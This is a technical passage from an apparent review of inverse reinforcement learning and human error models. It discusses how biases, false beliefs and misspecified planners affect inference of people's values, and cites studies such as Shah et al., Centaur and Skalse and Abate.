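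The evidence that the richer error model improves accuracy is weaker. Three-quarters of the way through a maze, the program's best guess was right 74 percent of the time. An ordinary Boltzmann program was right 33 percent of the time, no better than chance with three gems, but mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. A version of the ordinary program that knew in advance which positions would matter was right 80 percent of the time. At the same stage in the other three games, that version also guessed right more often than the richer program, though it usually assigned less probability to the true goal. Most of the practical gain therefore came from faster computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used their own model of the player to generate the test recordings of suboptimal play, which should have favoured their program.

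To check this, they tested it on other kinds of player. On recordings of five real people, it identified the goal 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in a word-building game. Setting q = 0.8 made simulated players explore only about 8 positions before moving, and accuracy in the maze fell to 53 percent. A person's goal seems harder to infer from her behaviour when she plans less.

The program also starts with a list of 3 to 20 possible goals, all of which a player might sensibly have. The list doesn't include getting stuck behind a locked door. When the program infers that a trapped player wanted the blue gem, it relies on this list as well as on the search model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that real people have infinitely many possible goals, and that many of these are only steps towards others.

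### False beliefs

The players in these mazes could all see the doors. Outside the laboratory, people often act on false beliefs, and an observer who doesn't know about those beliefs can misread them badly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. They also mention someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong bottle, or want the side effects.

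Beliefs and preferences are hard to infer together because choices depend on a combination of the two. If someone thinks the café is open with probability p and values a coffee there at u, her willingness to make the trip depends on p × u. This product is 1.8 for a woman with a belief of 0.9 and a value of 2, and also for a woman with a belief of 0.2 and a value of 9, so both make the same trips, however far away the café is. But if the café turns out to be closed, a machine should take the first woman home and drive the second, who values coffee more, to another café across town.

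In a Markov decision process, the problem is completely general. Suppose Q describes someone's behaviour, and choose any beliefs p̃ about what her actions lead to. Then define

$$\tilde R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Someone with these beliefs and this reward function has exactly the same Q, and so behaves the same way. Every set of beliefs therefore fits the behaviour, given a suitable reward function. This is true even if the person plans rationally, always choosing the best action according to her own beliefs and reward function.

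Rawat and Rust say that economics and machine learning both assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Economists usually also assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which removes the ambiguity by fixing p. Policy conclusions can depend on this assumption. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences and calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. If buyers underestimate what they'll spend on petrol, a model with rational expectations will treat part of that mistake as a preference for cars that use a lot of petrol, and its estimate of buyers' welfare will also be wrong.

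*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that an observer who knows a person's beliefs can learn more about their preferences when the person is uncertain. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20 percent reveals that she considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment. Her choices wouldn't reveal this ratio if she were certain about every patient. But if she overestimates risks, and the patients she puts at 20 percent are really at 10, an observer who relies on the true figure will wrongly conclude that she considers a missed case nine times as bad.

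Another approach is to let the person have false beliefs, but only those that a specified process would produce. *More than Irrational* models people who act optimally on beliefs distorted by limited memory. The program tracks the person's likely beliefs and estimates her memory limit at the same time. According to the paper, this is tractable because the memory process is explicit and has only a few parameters. The method depends on people forgetting in the way the model describes. Steinhardt and Evans mention a computer user who keeps forgetting his passwords. Because he remembers plenty of other short strings, a program might infer that he enjoys resetting his passwords.

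Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's walker could also have false beliefs. In one version, the detour passes a noodle shop that has closed. There are then at least two explanations for her taking the long way round. She may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program couldn't determine which was right from one walk, but it did infer how her beliefs and preferences were related. If she was sure the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether she likes them.

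### People who are still learning

Some errors go away with experience. A new subscriber to a film service may try a western, a musical and two comedies before she discovers she likes thrillers. A program that treats every choice as equally informative will infer that she has broad tastes.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person. After each choice, the learner finds out how much she enjoyed it, but the observer sees only the choices. What the observer can infer depends on how the learner improves.

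She may be a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. If her total regret over T choices is at most f(T), then an observer who always predicts that she'll most enjoy whatever she chose last time has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the observer only repeats her previous choice, so a machine that used this method would do about as well as she does.

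The guarantee cannot extend to the rest of her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any inference method, there is a no-regret learner about whom the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. This is because once she has settled on thrillers, she watches nothing else, whether she likes comedies nearly as much or can't stand them, so her choices reveal only her favourite.

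The other kind of learner keeps making Boltzmann-style errors, but her estimate of her own enjoyment gets closer to the truth. She is easier to understand than the first kind, because the observer can recover her whole reward function by turning the odds between her choices into differences in value, as with Carl's doughnuts. Her early experiments distort the odds, but they make up a shrinking share of the record.

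Both results assume that the learner eventually gets it right. *Preference Discovery* cites some support for this from economics experiments in which errors and biases decline with repeated choice, including the gap between what people will pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. But Anna has been driving to work for years and still has her journey times backwards. People also choose a career or a spouse only a few times, so for those decisions an observer may never see the later, better-informed choices that the method relies on.

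### Resource rationality

The models so far have separate formulas for impatience, shallow planning, bad memory and inexperience. It would be much better to have one principle from which all of them followed, and the strongest candidate is *resource rationality*, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have done most to develop. On this view, thinking takes time and effort, and people use the way of thinking that is best once those costs are included. If H is the set of procedures that a brain can run, a person uses

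$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\;\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid h] - \text{cost}(h)\big)$$

Suppose, for example, that the shopper who values a keyboard at $25 starts from the number in her head, 80, which is $55 too high. Each round of thinking halves the gap and costs her the equivalent of 50 cents, and every dollar of error in her price loses her 5 cents on average. The first round saves her $1.38 and the second 69 cents. A third would save only 34 cents, so she stops after two and offers $38.75, with a quarter of the gap remaining. If two rounds become her habit, every price she names will be a quarter of the way from $25 to the irrelevant number, so weighing the effort of thinking against its benefit produces the anchoring formula from the earlier example.

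Even hyperbolic discounting may have an explanation of this kind. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider someone who is perfectly patient but has to imagine future events in order to value them. What she imagines is right on average, but the noise in it increases with distance. Suppose its variance is σ²D for an event D days away, and that her general expectation about such events has a mean of zero and a variance of τ². Bayes' rule tells her to shrink what she imagines towards that mean. For an event with a true value of u, her average estimate is

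$$u \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2 D} = \frac{u}{1 + kD}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula, but it involves no impatience or temptation. Choices between sums of money on different dates can't distinguish the two accounts. A detour might distinguish them, because someone who expects her judgement to improve as she gets closer has no reason to avoid the doughnut shop. The accounts also call for different help. The tempted walker may want a machine that keeps her away from doughnuts, while the patient one needs better information about the café.

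Researchers have applied the same idea widely. The programme of a 2015 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, describes work that uses it to re-examine the evidence for human irrationality. If the idea is right, an error model could consist of just a few facts about how fast and how accurately people think, plus a rule for making the best of those limits. A mistake would then have a natural definition, as a choice that the person would change if thinking took no time or effort. A machine with plenty of computing power could do the rest of the thinking for that person.

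Armstrong and Mindermann accepted that one could, in theory, describe many biases as optimal in some range of ancestral environments, and that this would give some information about which planners are likely. But they thought it would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also wrongly assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

The second complaint applies to explanations that appeal to our ancestors, and a modeller can avoid it by asking which way of thinking is best for the person's own reward. But to answer that, she needs to know the reward. She can try to infer the two together, though this works only if she has independent knowledge of H and the costs. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* searches an enormous space of strategies for those that perform best, but it first has to define the basic mental operations that make up the strategies. If a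 modeller may choose the costs freely, she can make Carl's habit of taking the doughnut optimal for any reward by supposing that every other line of thought would have been too exhausting, which amounts to the indifferent planner again.

There are also mistakes that more thinking wouldn't obviously fix. Bob the smoker may have thought about cigarettes every day for twenty years.

### From one bias to many

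In most of these studies, the researchers knew which error to look for because they had designed the situation around it. With real behaviour, a modeller has to work out which error, if any, was involved. Someone who finishes a paper on the last possible day may be a naive discounter, may have thought the job would take an afternoon, may never plan more than a day ahead, or may have been sensibly waiting for a quiet day that never came. A modeller who includes all four explanations will usually find that each fits a single last-day paper tolerably well. But she would need a stricter deadline if the first is right, a better time estimate if the second is, a calendar if the third is, and no help if the fourth is.

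With more observations, a modeller can separate explanations like these. If the woman pays a friend to confiscate her phone, for example, she probably expects to be tempted. But the number of possible planners doubles with each bias that a person may or may not have. Ten biases give 1,024 planners, and that count ignores how strong each bias is and how they interact.

Most behavior probably reflects a combination of biases. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* reports a simple laboratory experiment in which people chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler with several slot machines. Of the models tested, the one that best fit their choices assumed both that they gradually forgot what they had learned and that they planned only partly ahead.

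It is also unclear how to fit different biases into one formula. *What are biases anyway* points out that they are different kinds of mathematical object. Bounded rationality limits which consequences a person works out, whereas other biases affect what she believes or how she compares options. A general planner could include any of them, but the biases would then be defined in terms of the person's preferences. According to the essay, this would be circular, because many accounts define her true preferences as whatever remains after removing the biases.

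Despite the impossibility results, the work on single biases showed that even a few walks to lunch can reveal a preference that the walker's most frequent choice hides, given the right family of planners. The description of that family can also be very short, and the program for a naive discounter takes about twenty lines. But a person had to choose the family each time, and had to decide that discounting was an error and that getting trapped behind a door wasn't a goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) considers it hopeless to know exactly which bias a real person is displaying.

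## Learning the mistakes from data

Instead of choosing a bias and fitting its strength, a modeller could train a neural network to learn the whole planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early test of this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They accepted from the impossibility theorem that some assumptions were necessary, and wanted to see how far a program could get with very few.

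One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. If a program wrongly attributes the lateness to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and may delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

### A planner that a program can train

The demonstrators in this experiment act in many different environments, so the planner takes a description of the environment, w, as well as a reward function. A neural network f with adjustable weights θ stands in for it. The program looks for weights and rewards that make the network's policies match the observed ones:

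$$\min_{\theta,\,R_1,\dots,R_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i,R_i),\,\pi_i\big)$$

Here π_i is the demonstrator's policy in environment i, and the loss 𝓛 is large when the network gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did.

The network imitates *value iteration*, a standard way to calculate the best policy. On a grid, value iteration starts with a guess at the value of each square and repeatedly updates these guesses using the rewards and the values of neighbouring squares. The network performs ten rounds of these updates, but with trainable weights in place of the fixed rule. In principle, training on a short-sighted demonstrator could produce weights that reduce the influence of distant rewards.

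The network is also *differentiable*, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in any of the network's numbers, including the rewards and the weights, would change the loss. The program can therefore learn how the demonstrator plans by adjusting the weights while the rewards stay fixed. It can also infer what a demonstrator who plans that way would want by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the rewards.

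Both of the paper's algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have special habits for particular tasks. The assumption is also not enough to separate values from mistakes. A demonstrator who wants R and pursues it everywhere behaves exactly like one who wants −R and always does the worst thing for it, and both plan consistently.

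Algorithm 1 also assumes that the modeller knows the reward on some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, freezes the network's weights, and infers the rewards on the rest. Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards and instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then uses it to infer an initial set of rewards, and finally adjusts the weights and rewards together.

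### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes. Seven squares in each maze carried a reward, which could be negative. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), and another saw only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one underestimated the chance that a move would slip, and the other overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula.

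Every demonstrator produced 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one maze. Algorithm 1 received the true rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received none, but it could simulate 7,000 optimal policies for its starting point. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained one network of the same kind to assume an optimal demonstrator and another to assume a Boltzmann demonstrator. They then had a program plan optimally for each inferred reward function and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it collected, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

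The last column below gives the paper's averages. The other two average its separate results for the demonstrators without and with noise.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
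| Joint learning without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average. But much of the gain came from coping with random noise, the one kind of error that IRL could already handle. A modeller who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and picked the matching standard assumption, would have averaged 85.7 percent, barely below Algorithm 2.

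There is stronger evidence that Algorithm 1 learned a bias. On the noisy naive discounter it collected 98.5 percent, against 77.3 percent for the Boltzmann assumption, and the results for the noisy sophisticated discounter were similar. But knowing the rewards didn't always help. Algorithm 2 did better with the overconfident demonstrator, for example. Shah and colleagues think this is because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal, which Algorithm 2 assumes and Algorithm 1 doesn't.

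The test was also rather easy to do well on. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality worked so well without noise because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is. A program that knows this location can go there and stay, even if it has misjudged every other square in the maze.

They were cautious about their result for a different reason. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation and applied it to the optimal demonstrator, the share rose from 86.9 percent with Algorithm 1 to 98.1 percent. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, and that for now a modeller would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human error.

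The exact planner did well on all the demonstrators without noise, including the five biased ones, but much worse on those with noise. It collected 8.7 percent on the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, and its average over all twelve demonstrators, 71.9 percent, was well below that of either algorithm. So the pessimistic comparison holds only for demonstrators who never act at random, and people sometimes do. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten every network, but the comparison doesn't include one.

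### Better predictions, worse rewards

Without its near-optimal start, Algorithm 2 fell from 86.4 percent to 2.6 percent, so the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet its predictions were the most accurate of any program in the experiment.

In the appendix, Shah and colleagues moved the walls, left the rewards where they were, and had each program predict the demonstrator's moves in the new mazes. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

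| Method | Moves predicted | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Joint learning without the near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint learning with it (Algorithm 2) | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The order is exactly reversed. This may be partly because several moves are often equally good, so a planner with exactly the right goal can still go up where the demonstrator went left. But equally good moves can't explain why the best predictor had such bad rewards.

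A likelier explanation is that training only required the two halves to produce the right moves *together*. The program could enter any numbers it liked on the map of rewards, provided that the network learned to read them. It might mark the demonstrator's favourite square with a low number, for example, and train the network to head for low numbers. The predictions would be excellent, but a second program that took the map at face value would avoid the favourite square. (The paper lists the same 2.6 percent for all twelve demonstrators. If that isn't a slip, the inferred rewards may have had hardly anything to do with the demonstrator.)

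Christiano had expected something like this when he told Cannell that the part of a model labelled "utility function" needn't represent what people value. The near-optimal start helps because training changes the weights gradually. A network that begins by choosing actions that earn high rewards tends to keep interpreting the map in roughly the same way, although nothing in the loss makes it do so. The same start would be a handicap with Anna, who is in a hurry but has her journey times backwards, because it favours the wrong explanation of her driving, that she plans well and loves trees.

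### Learning false beliefs from known goals

Algorithm 1 avoids private codes of this kind because its known rewards determine how the network must read the map. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had similarly used known goals to learn one kind of error, a false belief about the effects of one's actions. For instance, they cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who does so may steer a vehicle badly even though her actions would be nearly optimal if the world worked as she imagines.

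Let T(s′|s,a) be the probability that she *believes* action a has of leading from state s to state s′. On task i, with the known reward R_i, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with

$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q_i(s,a)$$

V_i is a smoothed version of the value of her best action. The program searches for the beliefs T that make her observed actions most likely. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share the same T, because she carries her beliefs about physics from one task to the next.

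A single task usually isn't enough to identify her beliefs. If she only ever aims at one target, the program can infer that she believes every action leads straight to it. With several targets, it has to find one set of beliefs that explains her routes to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, as if she had only mixed up the buttons.

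In a simulated maze, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of a demonstrator with false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues first learned those beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then gave them to the IRL program, which recovered accurate rewards on new tasks. A method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in support of this result. Their algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the demonstrator's beliefs too hard to learn.

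They also tried it on twelve people, who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most of them crashed a lot, as though they underestimated gravity. The program represented their beliefs about the game with seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, and inferred that they were playing as if the game ran slower than it did.

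The program then used those beliefs to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, it calculated where she expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 2.75 out of 7 without help and 5.25 with it.

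Here a machine improved on real people's performance by modelling a systematic error, which is the goal of this research. The study was small, though, and the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent. The lower speed alone may have made landing easier, so the higher success rate is imperfect evidence that the seven numbers captured what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues say that using more than seven numbers would require better ways of restricting the beliefs.

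Lunar Lander's rules specify the goal, but in ordinary life an experimenter has to know what a person wants in some situations before a program can work out what she wants in others. Suppose an experimenter pays Anna on several Saturdays to reach the office as early as she can, and she keeps taking the back road. A program that takes speed as her goal on those trips will infer that she thinks the back road is quicker, and will stop treating her weekday trips as evidence that she loves trees. To find out whether she does, it could watch her on a treeless road that she also wrongly believes is quick. These inferences assume that the money outweighed any pleasure in the scenery on Saturdays, and that she makes the same mistake on weekdays.

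### Large models of human choice

Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as differentiable planners improved. Researchers have since become much better at predicting human choices, but mostly with other methods. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychological experiments. This dataset, Psych-101, covers more than 60,000 people and over ten million choices.

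Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of its training. Its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.44 per choice, against 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each kind of experiment. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, and the specialised models about 57 percent. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments missing from its training data, including one with a new cover story and one on logical reasoning.

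Christiano's easy goal inference problem assumes that the machine has a complete table of what a person would do. Centaur roughly approximates part of such a table for the average laboratory participant. But Binz and colleagues trained it only to predict responses, so its training doesn't distinguish mistakes from choices that reflect what the person wanted.

Binz and colleagues come closest to a human-readable planner in a case study where participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that participants counted the good ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In these cases, participants had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more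 reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the first formula scored 181.7, the improved one 71.7 and Centaur 72.5.

In one small experiment, a formula of a few lines matched a model with 70 billion parameters, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes for a short theory of how people choose. The method is called scientific regret minimisation, where "regret" means lost accuracy, not lost value. The formula doesn't show whether following the majority is a mistake. To judge that, we would have to know whether the participants wanted the best product or just a decent one without much thought.

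### Predicting people without knowing their goals

Critics have mostly asked whether Centaur thinks like a person, but some of their experiments also bear on values. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions, which state what participants were supposed to do, from the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, even when given a false instruction to answer "J" every time. With only the sequence of choices left, it still beat them on two of the four.

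That last result is the most telling, since a list of button presses doesn't describe the options or the goal. Liu and Ding think Centaur exploits statistical patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat the previous answer or to alternate. They also found that it predicted significantly better with the original text, so it does use some of the context. A commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but hadn't refuted the wider programme, because they tested only four tasks.

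A model can predict a person's choices well without representing what the person wants. Suppose a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the rates swap halfway through. If she wants to win, she will change machines soon after the swap. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be wrong when she changes and right nearly everywhere else, because her earlier choices already reflect her wish to win.

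In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play this game with its own previous choices as input instead of human choices. In some runs it never changed machines after the swap, although it had been better than the original Llama at predicting a simulated player's next move. In a second game, Centaur also failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for that game, with Centaur exploring about as much as people do and scoring 54 points to people's 53, so its behaviour there remains in dispute.

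Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur could model almost any data with some regularity, including a memory that improves over time. A theory of the mind ought to rule out such patterns. The same objection applies to an unrestricted learned planner, because it excludes no reward function. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that other language models, given only a description of one of the tasks, fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, so very different mechanisms can evidently produce the same predictions.

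Later work used Centaur to develop theories of choice. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), language-model agents designed experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The theories were then tested against ten experiments with real people, but here too only on how well they predicted people's choices.

Psych-101 may still be useful for separating values from mistakes, because in many of its experiments people play for points. Shah and colleagues had to simulate thousands of tasks with known rewards, while Psych-101 contains records of real people attempting similar tasks. A program could learn from these records how people pursue a given score, and then use that to infer what people want when nobody has stated their purpose. It would have to assume that the participants wanted the points. Someone who clicks the same button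 forty times may be bad at the game, or may only want to finish quickly.

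## How wrong the error model can be before the inferred values go wrong

None of these methods produces an exact model of how people plan, and probably none ever will. How much this matters depends on what a small error in the model does to the inferred values. If a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values, researchers can improve their models gradually and expect the inferred values to improve too. But a nearly correct model may be of very little use if a tiny error can reverse the inferred values.

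### Wrong values that predict well

Steinhardt and Evans describe a procrastinator, Alice, who left her paper until the last of nine days. A program that allowed only for random noise wrongly inferred that she didn't care about it. A simplified version shows how its confidence grew so high. Suppose the program assumes that Alice puts the work off on 73 percent of days if she doesn't care and 27 percent if she does. Each day of waiting multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by about 2.7, so after six days they are about 400 to 1. A naive discounter would wait whether or not she cared, so a program that allows for this bias learns little from the delay. More data makes the noise-only program's estimate worse, and Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the two programs would grow with a longer deadline. Alice's work on the ninth day corrects the estimate, but by then a machine trying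 to help her might have turned down the assignment on her behalf.

Alice's behavior does at least contradict the program's predictions eventually. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 percent of her actions. A program that models her goal correctly could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal and mispredicts two days, it scores worse than the program that has her values completely wrong.

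Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the correct account should also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student revises before an exam. They call the objection reasonable but give a historical example of why relying on it is risky. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time the language models that predicted text best left this structure out and used only the preceding few words.

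Day 100 may also be missing from the data. A website might record that a student reads her course notes every day, but not that she passes the exam and gets a job. Then the wrong account makes no errors on the recorded data. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. But a modeller would need to know something about the person's goals to identify those predictions.

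### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the common models can absorb. Suppose the modeller assumes a planner f, but the demonstrator actually uses a planner g. If the true reward is R\*, the modeller sees the policy g(R\*). With unlimited data, she settles on a reward R̂ that would produce the same policy under her own model:

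$$f(\hat R) = g(R^{*})$$

The model f tolerates g if R̂ is always equivalent to R\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters when the best policy isn't available. If a machine has inferred only that Carl likes soup best, it has no basis for choosing whether to bring him a salad or a doughnut when the soup runs out.

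They prove that the assumed model of behavior, f, tolerates the demonstrator's actual behavior, g, only if she behaves exactly as f predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. In that case, mistaking her errors for preferences changes the inferred reward only to an equivalent one.

They apply this to the optimal model, the Boltzmann model and the *maximum-entropy model*, which assumes that the demonstrator maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping her actions unpredictable.

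| Assumed model | When it finds the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the demonstrator takes all the optimal actions and no others | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | If the best action is the most likely one in every state | If her errors follow the Boltzmann formula, with any β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | If her errors follow the maximum-entropy formula, with any α |

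The optimal model tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more under the weaker standard, because the pattern of the demonstrator's errors doesn't matter as long as she chooses the best action more often than any other. The same assumption made low temperatures work in the chess experiments. It fails for anyone whose most frequent choice is a mistake, as Anna's is when she is in a hurry.

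Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. The true β can depend on what the person wants, but not on the situation. If Carl chooses more carefully at breakfast than at lunch, the inferred values will still identify his favourite dish at each meal, but they may be wrong about whether a better breakfast would make up for a worse lunch. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the corresponding result for α.

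The maximum-entropy model falls between the other two. It can predict that someone will prefer a worse action because that action leaves more options open. Suppose one turning leads to a single parking space worth 1, and another leads to ten spaces worth 0 each. With α = 1, having ten spaces to choose from adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the value of the second turning, so the model predicts that Anna will take the worse turning 79 percent of the time.

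### Why a slightly wrong discount rate can matter so much

Skalse and Abate also proved that none of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. They first presumed that a small error in either would do little harm, and left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that even a small error is not guaranteed to do little harm.

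The *STARC distance* between two rewards is half the distance between them after removing the parts of each that can't affect the ranking of policies and scaling what remains to a length of one. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. If the modeller's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no method can guarantee that the inferred reward will be less than 0.5 from the true one. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, where 90 degrees would mean that they are unrelated.

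For example, suppose someone can have a reward of 1,000 now or 1,009 at the next step, and her discount factor is 0.99. The later reward is worth about 999 to her now, so she should take the 1,000, and under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 she does so about 75 percent of the time. A modeller who knows that the immediate reward is 1,000 but assumes a factor of 0.98 will infer that the later reward is about 1,019. A machine that uses this inferred reward and the correct factor to plan for her will calculate that waiting is worth about 1,009 and make her wait. With rewards of around 100,000, assuming 0.9899 instead of 0.99 would be enough to cause the same problem.

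The general reason lies in the self-cancelling rewards described earlier, which pay Anna in advance for reaching a state and take the payment back when she leaves. They cancel only at the discount factor that she uses. At a different factor, γ′, there is something left over:

$$\gamma h(s') - h(s) = \big[\gamma' h(s') - h(s)\big] + (\gamma - \gamma')\,h(s')$$

The part in brackets cancels at γ′, but the last term is a real reward for reaching s′. Even if the two discount factors differ only slightly, this reward can outweigh everything else the person wants, because h can be as large as we like. We can't infer the size of h from her behaviour, because the rewards from h cancel whenever she makes a choice.

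A machine that also planned with 0.98 would still make the right choice in the example, because its two errors would cancel. But they might not cancel in a new environment, and one of the main reasons to infer a reward is to handle new environments.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem because behaviour reveals only the average reward over an action's possible results. Suppose the motorway has a 10 percent chance of a jam. If a clear run is worth 1 and a jam −9, the average is zero. It is also zero if they are worth 100 and −900, so Anna would drive the same way in either case. But if the modeller puts the chance of a jam at 11 percent, the first average becomes −0.1 and the second −10.

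Skalse and Abate also consider small differences between the assumed and actual policies, whatever the cause. They prove that a model is robust to all such differences only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. When all reward functions are allowed, no planner that varies smoothly with the reward has this property, so the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy planners lack it. With β = 1, Carl takes the doughnut on 50.05 percent of days if he prefers it by 0.002, and on 49.95 percent if he prefers the salad by the same amount. These rewards are exact opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the model could lead to inferring one instead of the other.

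The STARC distance makes this error look worse than it is, because it scales every reward to the same length and so doesn't measure how much is at stake. If β is 1, giving Carl the wrong lunch would lower his reward by only 0.002. But if Carl chooses almost at random, with β = 0.001, the same behaviour implies a reward difference of 2.

### When a better model gives better values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their setting, a list of numbers, θ, describes the reward, and the modeller chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in her model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if the model gives the person's actions their true probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the true ones.

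When actions can take any value in a continuous range, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the inferred θ is badly wrong. This is true even if every recorded action was the one she was most likely to take. In the paper's example, the data consist of one action, a number between 0 and 1. The demonstrator gives actions in a tiny window around that number a billion times more weight than the model does, but only if her true θ is below 0.001. If the window is narrow enough, she hardly ever departs from the model, but the only recorded action falls inside the window.

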